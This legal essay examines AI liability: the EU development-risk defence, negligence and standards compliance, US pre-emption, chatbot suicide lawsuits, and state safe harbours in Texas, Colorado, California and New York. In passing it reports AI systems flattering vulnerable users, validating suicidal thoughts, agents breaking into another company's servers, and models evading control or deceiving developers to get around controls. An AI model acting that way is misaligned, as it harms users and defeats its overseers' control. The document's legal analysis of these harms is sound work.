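Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot knows that it occasionally invents a dose, perhaps once in 50,000 conversations, but cannot predict which conversation will go wrong. Burton would treat this as a known risk, like the risk of an infected bag of blood. The developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody understands why the model invents doses, since doctors knew that transfusions could cause this form of hepatitis before anyone had identified the virus.

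### What a list can prove

A developer proves very little merely by pointing out that no annex, standard or code mentioned the failure that harmed the victim. The Court of Justice has held that the defence is not judged by an industry's safety standards alone, and those who write lists often leave out risks they know about, as EU legislators did with non-consensual sexual imagery in the original AI Act.

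A risk's omission from a list is better evidence that nobody could have known about it if the people who compiled the list looked for it. Suppose a standards committee reviewed all the published research on speech recognition, tested several systems on quiet voices and recorded that it found no problem. The provider of the emergency-call system could cite that record in its defence. The defence would still fail if the committee had overlooked an accessible study of whispering.

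A public list that names the risk is evidence against a developer's claim that nobody could have known about it. Such lists are already extensive, and the AIR 2024 taxonomy alone has 314 categories. A failure that no law applying to the product mentions may still be named in a competitor's published acceptable use policy.

A court should not treat every entry as proof that the defect was discoverable. Almost any AI failure will fit one of the 314 categories. If that were enough to defeat the defence, it could never succeed for AI, which legislators can hardly have intended when they kept it in a directive that expressly covers software. The provider would have learned much less about whispered calls from an entry on "unreliable outputs" than from one on speech recognition for people who cannot speak normally, especially if the latter cited a test it could have run.

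A taxonomy published after the damage doesn't show that anyone knew of the risk beforehand, but it may cite earlier studies that do.

Incident databases can be stronger evidence than taxonomies because they describe events that have happened. If a public database contains a report of another company's emergency-call system ignoring a whisper, the provider can no longer call the failure unimaginable. Izquierdo Grau makes this argument about cybersecurity. EU law requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to maintain a European database of vulnerabilities, and manufacturers can consult it while they control a product. He concludes that a manufacturer could not plead the defence for a vulnerability that was discovered after release.

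That conclusion is convincing once someone has recorded the vulnerability, but less convincing when the victim is the first to suffer an attack that no database yet mentions. Even then, the developer would still have to show that existing methods of searching for vulnerabilities could not have revealed this one.

The developer has the burden of proof, which makes its case harder because it must prove a negative. In practice, it would need an expert to survey the research, incident reports and testing methods available up to the date of the damage and explain why none of them would have revealed the defect, and the victim's expert could rebut this with one good counterexample.

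### Whether an unpredictable output is an undiscoverable defect

Scholars disagree about how far AI developers can still rely on the defence. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas (2020), whom Izquierdo Grau quotes, expect it to play a key role in accidents with automated vehicles. They accept that its requirements are very high but think it will be especially important for learning algorithms, which may prove inadequate and cause avoidable accidents. This view has some appeal because a car may meet a combination of weather, road markings and human behaviour that has never occurred, and its engineers may honestly say that nobody could have known what it would do.

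Izquierdo Grau replies that unpredictability is an implicit risk of every product that contains AI, so it cannot be an unknown one. A manufacturer that sells such a product accepts that it will sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted. He also objects that Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas confuse the defence with the question of whether the algorithm is defective. They would weigh the probability and seriousness of accidents against the cost of a safer design, but that cost does not affect whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

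The Directive's recital on unexpected behaviour supports this reply. Izquierdo Grau also argues, less convincingly, that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they draw on data from the whole fleet. More data may make surprises rarer, but it doesn't let the manufacturer predict the next one.

The outcome will probably depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. Take the coding assistant that gives a customer dangerous medical advice because its developer had trained it on insecure code. A court could describe the defect in at least three ways:

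- **An AI model may behave unexpectedly.** Everyone knew this, so the defence would always fail.
- **This assistant would give this advice to this customer.** Nobody could have known this, so the defence would nearly always succeed.
- **Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.** Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025, so the date of the damage becomes important.

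The last description is the most sensible. The first would abolish a defence that legislators chose to keep, and the second repeats the argument about individual bags of blood that Burton rejected. The last description also suggests that Izquierdo Grau's main argument is too broad, because knowing that a system can surprise people is different from knowing about a particular type of dangerous behaviour.

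Even so, a developer whose assistant caused harm before 2025 would not necessarily win, because it could have run the same experiment sooner. The developer would reply that nobody had any reason to ask a coding assistant about medicine. That reply would help against a negligence claim, which depends on reasonable care, but Article 11(1)(e) doesn't mention reasonable effort. A court might still accept that the state of knowledge did not include the result of an experiment nobody had reason to try, but no court has yet applied the 2024 wording.

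The defence is in some ways hard to use for software. A developer can run a model millions of times before release, vary the inputs and read the results, whereas the harm from thalidomide appeared only after pregnant women had taken it. If an ordinary question produces a dangerous output, the developer will struggle to show that nobody could have found it by asking the same question earlier.

The defence is more plausible for harms that develop slowly in people. A developer can't learn from running a model overnight what a year of daily conversation does to a teenager's mental health. If there were no studies of such users, related research or complaints, a developer might truthfully say that nobody could have discovered the danger. The defence is now largely unavailable for emotional dependence and self-harm, because lawsuits and developers' own announcements have made those dangers public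 since 2025. But a new kind of product, such as a companion robot for infants, might cause harms that nobody has had the chance to study.

### Countries that exclude the defence

National law determines whether the developer can use the defence at all. Finland and Luxembourg had excluded it for all products by the time of the 2001 blood judgment. Other countries excluded it only for certain products. Izquierdo Grau cites medicines and food in Spain, and blood and pharmaceutical products in France and Germany. These narrower exclusions would not affect most AI systems.

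The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended the exclusions, but the Council insisted on keeping them, and Article 18 of the final Directive preserves them. A country that wants to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. The exclusion can remain as broad as before, so Finland and Luxembourg could keep denying the defence to every manufacturer, including AI developers.

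New exclusions must meet stricter conditions. They must apply to specific categories of products, serve a public interest such as health or security, and go no further than necessary. The country must notify the Commission of its plan and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could probably justify an exclusion for self-driving cars or AI that diagnoses cancer. An exclusion for all AI would be harder to justify, because it would cover spelling checkers as well as surgical robots.

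Izquierdo Grau considers this power essential because it allows countries to stop developers from using the defence for AI, but he warns that it could lead to unequal treatment. If Finland keeps its exclusion, a Finnish victim could recover compensation for a failure that nobody could have discovered at the time, while a Spanish victim of the same failure could not. A developer that sells one model throughout the EU would be unwise to rely on the defence when deciding how much insurance to buy.

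### How often the defence has succeeded

There is little evidence about the use of this defence. After an inconclusive consultation on reforming the 1985 Directive, the Commission decided in 2000 that it needed better data, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*. It commissioned two studies. One, by the Italian research institute Fondazione Rosselli, found that use of the defence in Europe was "still rather limited".

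The defence may still help manufacturers despite its limited use. It may persuade some victims not to sue or to accept a smaller settlement, and neither would appear in court records. A defendant won with it in *Scholten*, but that supplier had followed the relevant guidance, and the best available test could not have found the virus. An AI developer that skipped an obvious test would be in a much worse position.

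Better data should become available under the 2024 Directive. Article 19 requires countries to publish final product liability judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The database won't include settlements or unappealed rulings by lower courts, so it may take years to show how the defence works for AI.

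## Checking whether following standards answers a negligence claim

Some victims, such as companies claiming for their own losses, can't use product liability law. They may still be able to sue in negligence, where the developer's conduct is the main issue. Evidence that the developer followed a recognised standard helps the developer more here than in a claim about a defective product, but it rarely decides the case.

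### Why an industry's habits do not settle the matter

The leading American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's decision about radios on tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges up the coast to New York when a gale rose, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast. The masters of the *Montrose* and *Hooper* missed the broadcasts because their radios, which they had bought themselves, didn't work.

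The tugs' owner could point out that only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. Hand replied that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, so an industry's practice is persuasive evidence of what is prudent but does not determine it. The owner was liable because a suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable. Formally, Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy, but American lawyers cite the case for the general rule in negligence.

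Hand also briefly discussed a statute, in a passage directly relevant to risk lists. The statute required a radio *transmitter* so that a ship could call for help. Hand held that it had no bearing on the case, because the tugs had needed a receiver to hear weather reports. Even excellent transmitters would not have shown whether the owner took reasonable care over the weather.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that passes every required test for dangerous chemistry and then releases a model that flatters vulnerable users. The test results are evidence of care about chemistry but not about flattery. The developer might add that its competitors didn't test for flattery either, but Hand thought that when some in a trade have found a precaution necessary, a court can say that "they were right, and the others too slack". In October 2023 Sharma and colleagues, many of them at the AI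 company Anthropic, published a set of tests for sycophancy. OpenAI would therefore have struggled to argue that nobody in the industry knew how to measure sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, states the modern rule in its Restatements, which are not legislation but which courts often follow. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm, complying with a relevant statute is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury can still find that reasonable care required further precautions. Section 13 treats compliance with custom the same way. Section 4 of the separate 1998 Restatement on product liability applies a similar rule to defects. A court can consider compliance with a safety regulation, but compliance does not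 rule out a defect as a matter of law.

Section 16 does give defendants one firm protection, which is that they are not negligent for omitting a precaution that would have forced them to break a statute. This will seldom help with an unlisted failure, because a rule that never mentions a risk is unlikely to forbid precautions against it. But a privacy statute, for example, might prohibit a chatbot company from reading users' conversations, and a victim could not then hold the company negligent for failing to read them.

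As in EU product liability law, breaking a rule has a much stronger effect than following one. Under section 14, a defendant that violates a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this **negligence per se**. The victim of an unlisted failure can't rely on this rule and must prove negligence another way.

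### When courts give compliance more weight

According to a comment to section 4, a court might accept a regulation as the full measure of safety if it is recent, addresses the specific design or warning issue in dispute, and came from a full, fair and expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the manufacturer withheld important information from the regulator.

English courts reason in a similar way. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a steel part of an artificial hip broke about three years after surgery. The High Court rejected the patient's claim. It held that compliance with regulatory standards was not an automatic defence but could weigh heavily, because the regulator had set them at a level it considered safe. *Wilkes* was a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, not a negligence claim, so it applies here only by analogy.

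*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) is a closer precedent because it dealt with employers accused of carelessness. Workers in English knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels mostly between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels. The Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the end of the 1980s, even though some workers were at risk below the limit. But two large employers were liable for damage from the mid-1980s onwards because they had known more about that risk than the rest of the industry.

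The code protected ordinary employers because it dealt with noise, the hazard that injured the workers. It would not have been a defence to a claim about cotton dust. An AI rule has the same limit when a failure isn't on its list, because nobody who wrote the rule weighed that risk or decided how much precaution was enough. Even a recent standard from an excellent committee can be irrelevant for this reason.

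The treatment of the two large employers matters even more for AI because the biggest developers often know more about their models than the people who write the standards. They have private test results and millions of user complaints. A developer that knows about a risk can't excuse itself by saying that a standards committee didn't know about it, so compliance is a particularly weak answer to a failure that was known but omitted.

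If a failure was **discoverable but not looked for**, compliance can help the provider when the standard prescribes a way of searching for hazards. Suppose the provider of the emergency-call system had followed such a standard, hired independent testers, asked emergency dispatchers what kinds of call worried them, and recorded the answers. If nobody mentioned whispering, the record would be evidence that the provider had taken care to find failures like this one. The victim could reply that any competent search would have included quiet voices, and a jury would have to decide. A provider that only ran a fixed set of accent tests would have no such evidence.

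A developer hardly needs the standard as a defense if the failure was undiscoverable at the time, because negligence covers only foreseeable risks. Its duty changes once the first reports arrive, and it may be negligent if it can update its model but ignores credible complaints, even if the original release was careful.

### The American exception for federally approved products

A US manufacturer can sometimes escape the general rule through **pre-emption**, in which federal law displaces state law, including claims for damages. If a claim is pre-empted, the court dismisses it without asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Three Supreme Court cases about medical products show that pre-emption depends heavily on what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed.

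| Case | What the FDA had reviewed | Effect on the patient's state-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996) | Whether a pacemaker lead was substantially equivalent to products already on sale | The claims could proceed |
| *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) | The safety and effectiveness of a particular balloon catheter, including its design and label | Federal law displaced the claims |
| *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) | A drug and its label, but with little attention to the injection method that caused the injury | The claim could proceed |

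Both device cases depended on the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which prohibit states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In each case, the Court therefore had to decide whether the FDA had imposed any requirements on the device.

In *Lohr*, the FDA had largely not assessed whether the pacemaker lead was safe. It had cleared the lead through the 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an older one. The older device might never have undergone a safety review, so the comparison could show that the new lead was no worse without showing that it was safe. The Court noted that the 510(k) process took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a full review.

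The catheter in *Riegel* had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's full review. The FDA had weighed the device's probable benefits against its probable risks, and the manufacturer then needed permission to change the design or label in ways that affected safety. A jury verdict that the catheter should have had a different design would have contradicted the FDA's decision. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer departed from the approved design or broke another FDA requirement, as long as the state-law duty matches the federal one.

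*Riegel* is the most important of these cases for unlisted failures because FDA approval covers a device's whole design, so the protection does not depend on whether the FDA considered the way the device failed. A list, by contrast, protects a developer only for the subjects on it. If a federal agency approved an AI model under a similar statute and the model then failed in a way nobody at the agency had imagined, a court would probably reject a claim that the developer should have designed it differently.

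In *Wyeth*, Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with a nausea drug by a method called IV push. The FDA-approved label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to avoid that method. The statute has no clause displacing claims about prescription drugs, so the manufacturer argued that it could not have complied with both the FDA and a state-law duty to give a stronger warning.

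The Court disagreed. FDA rules allowed the manufacturer to strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. In *Merck v Albrecht* (2019), the Court added that a manufacturer needs to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA said it would not approve the change. A manufacturer would struggle to show this for a risk it never raised with the FDA.

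In *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011), the Court held that federal law displaced claims over inadequate warnings on generic drugs, because their makers must use the same label as the brand-name drug and can't strengthen it on their own. Most AI developers can add a safeguard to a hosted model without asking anyone, so in this respect they resemble the company in *Wyeth*.

No federal agency approves general-purpose models the way the FDA approved the catheter, although bills in Congress could introduce some form of approval. AI products that already need FDA permission, such as software that reads medical scans, have mostly used the 510(k) process. If their developers pleaded pre-emption, a patient could cite *Lohr* and argue that the FDA compared the software with an earlier product without examining the failure that caused the harm.

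### What the EU proposed for claims based on fault

Product liability law is largely uniform across the EU, but negligence law is mostly national. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have changed the rules of evidence but not each country's definition of fault.

Article 4 of the proposal contained a **presumption of causation**. A victim often can't show how a developer's carelessness led a model to produce a particular output, so the court would have presumed that link if three conditions held:

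1. The defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty of care intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The victim had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

For the emergency-call system, a caller would have had to prove a breach and show that the low priority delayed the ambulance. The court could then have presumed that the breach led the system to assign the low priority, though the provider could have rebutted this.

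The proposal narrowed the condition about fault with its own list. A claim against the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. The list left out the duty to search for foreseeable risks, although a court would have considered the results of the provider's risk management. Failing to think about whispering would therefore not have triggered the presumption by itself. The caller would have had to argue that the system was not accurate or robust enough, which is plausible here but would be harder for a failure that is difficult to measure.

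Victims of systems outside the high-risk list would have had less help. They would have had to find a duty in some other law, which is the problem Wachter raises about unlisted systems. And the presumption would have applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for them to prove the causal link.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

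### What national law decides now

Without the directive, the result depends on which country's law applies, usually that of the country where the damage occurred. French law is broad, because Article 1240 of the Civil Code makes anyone whose fault causes damage pay for it, even if the damage is purely financial. If a fraud detector wrongly locked a customer out of an account, the customer could therefore claim for the resulting fees, but would have to prove fault and causation.

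German law restricts such claims more. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so it does not normally cover purely financial loss. Section 823(2) can cover it if the defendant broke a law intended to protect people like the victim. If a court decided that a duty in the AI Act protects individuals against financial loss, a victim could recover that loss after a listed failure but not after an unlisted one. Courts have not yet settled which of the Act's duties qualify.

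German law is more generous to victims in one respect. Since a 1968 ruling about a contaminated vaccine that killed a farmer's chickens, a manufacturer has had to disprove its own fault once the victim has shown that a defect in the product caused the injury. Following technical standards helps the manufacturer do this, but German courts usually treat the standards as a minimum. A manufacturer that knows of a danger the standard does not address must still deal with it.

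### The dispute over reviving the directive

The European Parliament debated the subject again on 22 October 2026, and the debate split the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should pay for harm, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger should. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

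Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, opposed this. According to Stanciuc, she argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also said repeatedly that the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents.

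The disagreement had sharpened after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The centre-right isn't wholly united either. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who thought the incidents had exposed gaps in the law.

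Kokalari is right that companies need time to apply existing rules. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate anyone. The new Product Liability Directive covers many personal injuries, but if an escaped AI agent damages a company's servers, the company still has to rely on national law.

Reviving the 2022 text would not do much to cover testing, as Van Sparrentak wants. The proposed presumption required a breach of duty, and for high-risk systems it had to be one of the listed duties. A developer whose agent escapes during a test might not have breached any of them. Covering testing would therefore require a different design, such as a duty of care that applies to development itself or liability without fault.

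### The chatbot cases in the United States

American courts are hearing many claims over harms that are unlisted or barely regulated. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims, that product liability law did not apply to a service or to ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

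In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects rather than from ideas expressed in it. According to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), she also accepted that the defendants owed a duty sufficient for a negligence claim, and let Garcia plead negligence per se for an alleged breach of a Florida statute against the online exploitation of children. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

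No court will now decide that in *Garcia*. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the wrongful-death case *Raine v OpenAI* in San Francisco, and it is still pending. Their *First Amended Complaint* combines strict product liability with claims that OpenAI was negligent in designing ChatGPT and in failing to warn about it. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

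In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. Families filed four more cases in October. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

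#### Whether the defendants have pleaded compliance

Neither company is known to have argued that it met a safety standard or framework. Character Technologies' core arguments for dismissal did not include compliance, but evidence of care is rarely appropriate in a motion to dismiss. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists OpenAI's defenses as lack of causation, the user's own fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may also have pleaded compliance.

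OpenAI relied on rules that it had written for its users. According to Gizmodo, it argued that Adam needed his parents' permission to use ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms by discussing self-harm and bypassing safety measures. A jury might reduce the damages because of Adam's conduct, but that conduct would do little to show whether OpenAI tested its safeguards properly, particularly if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers in distress would break the rules.

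The argument that the chatbot referred Adam to help 100 times is closer to a compliance defence, because it relies on a recognised safeguard as evidence of care. The family's lawyer replies that the chatbot also validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and gave advice on methods. If that is true, the referrals show only that one safeguard worked some of the time.

OpenAI also had little to comply with when Adam died in April 2025. California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Defendants in cases about later deaths may therefore plead compliance more often. That defense would be strongest for the risk the protocol addresses, and much weaker if a chatbot that followed the protocol harmed someone by encouraging a delusion.

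When no standard covers a harm, a defendant is more likely to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT supplied information he used in his planning and that OpenAI had no adequate way to pass dangerous conversations to a human reviewer. As with the development-risk defence, the result may depend on how broadly the court describes the risk. OpenAI may well have been unable to foresee this attack, but a developer can much more easily foresee that some user will discuss plans for violence.

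A developer that cites its own safety framework to a jury as evidence of care also takes a risk, because the plaintiff can ask for its internal records and compare them with what it promised. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, the age ratings it gave its app, and guardrails that users can easily get around. OpenAI can still contest these allegations.

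## Checking whether a US statute grants a safe harbour outright

An American legislature can decide in advance what compliance is worth by writing a defence into a statute. The statute's own wording then overrides the general rules on defect and negligence. People tend to call all such defences safe harbours, although they protect developers from very different things. Four questions help to tell them apart:

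1. Which list or framework must the developer follow?
2. Does the protection work against the attorney general (the state's chief legal officer, who enforces most of these laws), against private claimants, or against both?
3. Can the other side rebut it?
4. Does it cover harms that the framework never addressed?

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which covers data breaches rather than AI, shows how strong such a defence can be. If a company's written cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, the company has an affirmative defence (one it must prove) against private claims that poor security caused a breach. Claimants can dispute that the programme conformed, but they lose if it did. Because the test applies to the programme as a whole, the company probably keeps its defence even if the hackers used a method that no framework mentions.

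An AI law that granted a safe harbour outright for following a recognised framework would shield developers from many unlisted failures. Texas and Colorado also tied defences to a recognised framework, but those defences were much weaker.

### Texas: a defence against the attorney general

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices. These include developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce these prohibitions, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure.

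The Act's defence requires a company to discover its own violation, so it is narrower than the summary lawyers often give, "follow NIST and you are safe", which refers to the US standards agency. The company can discover the violation in several ways, such as through user feedback or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. A company that complied with the framework but learned of the violation from the attorney general's letter wouldn't meet the discovery requirement.

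The Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, though the attorney general can rebut that presumption. Both protections apply when the attorney general sues for penalties. TRAIGA creates no private right to sue, but it also doesn't extend its defences to ordinary negligence or product liability claims.

Developers don't need the NIST defence for most unlisted failures because TRAIGA's prohibitions depend on intent. If a homework assistant starts encouraging a depressed student to self-harm because of an unintended fault, its developer probably hasn't violated TRAIGA. The student's family can still sue under Texas tort law, and the developer can offer its compliance with the NIST framework only as evidence of care.

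### What the NIST framework asks for

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and training.
- **Map** asks what the system is for, who will use it and whom it might affect.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking risks.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to act on, and responding when something goes wrong.

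NIST divides these functions into 72 narrower outcomes and sets no passing threshold for them. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, and it doesn't certify anyone. The Generative AI Profile, which TRAIGA names, followed in July 2024. It adds 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it.

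Some of the outcomes deal directly with unexpected risks. Under Measure 3.1, an organisation should have people and methods to identify "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks. Under Manage 2.3, it should follow procedures for responding when somebody identifies a previously unknown risk. Under Measure 1.1, it should document the risks it will not or cannot measure.

A defence based on this framework would work much like a harmonised standard that prescribes how to search for hazards, so it could cover a failure that the framework doesn't list. In the case of the whispered emergency calls, passing two tests would not be enough. The provider would also have to show how it identified the people who call an emergency line, how it looked for unexpected errors and what it did with complaints. A provider that could show it had done this well would have a claim to protection even though NIST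 never mentions whispering, but one that left dispatchers' complaints unread would not.

A process framework therefore covers more failures than a list of tests, but it requires more of the company. It is also harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to prove that the company's search for unknown risks was too poor to "substantially" comply, and the company could produce hundreds of pages of minutes and risk registers in its defence.

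A strong safe harbour built on the framework could also protect developers from liability for failures that were **known but omitted**. Manage 1.3 allows an organisation to respond to a high-priority risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or *accepting* it. A developer could identify the whispering problem, record that a fix would delay the launch, accept the risk and argue that it had followed the framework. A negligence court would ask whether accepting the risk was reasonable, but the framework sets no fixed standard for this because it leaves risk tolerance to the organisation.

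TRAIGA refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change the Texas standard without a vote by the state legislature. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. If NIST drops a risk from the profile, a developer that ignores that risk no longer departs from the profile in that respect, but the duty of reasonable care under state law stays the same.

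### Colorado: a defence that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the best-known American law with a NIST defence. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it played a large role in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

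A company that followed the Act's detailed duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. It would also have had an affirmative defence if it discovered *and cured* a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Texas lists similar ways to discover a violation, but its version of the defence doesn't require a cure.

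The Act also expressly limited its presumption and defence to enforcement by the attorney general and left every other claim and remedy unaffected. Private claimants, such as a rejected job applicant with a discrimination claim under older law, would therefore have faced no new obstacle.

These provisions never applied. The legislature first postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the 2024 Act will not take effect. Developers therefore cannot rely on the Colorado defence.

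Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and requires transparency and documentation. It drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, sets a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, and can be enforced only by the attorney general.

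The change removed a defence for businesses, but it also removed the main duty for which they would have needed it. The old duty covered any foreseeable cause of discrimination, whether or not a rule named that cause, so the attorney general has lost a tool well suited to unlisted failures. Repealing the defence does not help victims of those failures, because the defence would not have taken anything from them.

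### California and New York: lists of catastrophes without a defence

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Both laws require these developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus around this approach. The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in two steps.

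The harm must be very large. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure **more than 50 people**, or to cause **more than $1 billion** in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
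- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and the amended Act uses SB 53's figures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft federal bill by Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm above the same two limits.

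Many harms fall below these thresholds. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not qualify, because it is only one death. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may fit the list of mechanisms, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion. Some harms are outside the definition however large they become. If a popular chatbot gave the same wrong dose of a medicine to thousands of people and 300 of them died, a lawyer would struggle to find an entry that fits, because the model did not assist with a weapon, commit an obvious crime or escape anyone's control. The deaths also might not count as a single incident.

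The duty to report incidents is slightly broader. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control over a frontier model qualifies if it causes even one death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also qualifies if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Neither law requires a report when a model under normal control gives a user fatal advice.

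Complying gives a developer only modest protection. SB 53 lets it satisfy the reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent, but this safe harbour covers only reporting. Neither law gives the developer a defence to a damages claim, so SB 53 does not prevent the family of a suicide victim in California from suing. The developer could offer its published framework as evidence of care. The family could reply, citing *The T.J. Hooper*, that a plan to prevent mass-casualty attacks is not evidence of care for an individual user in distress.

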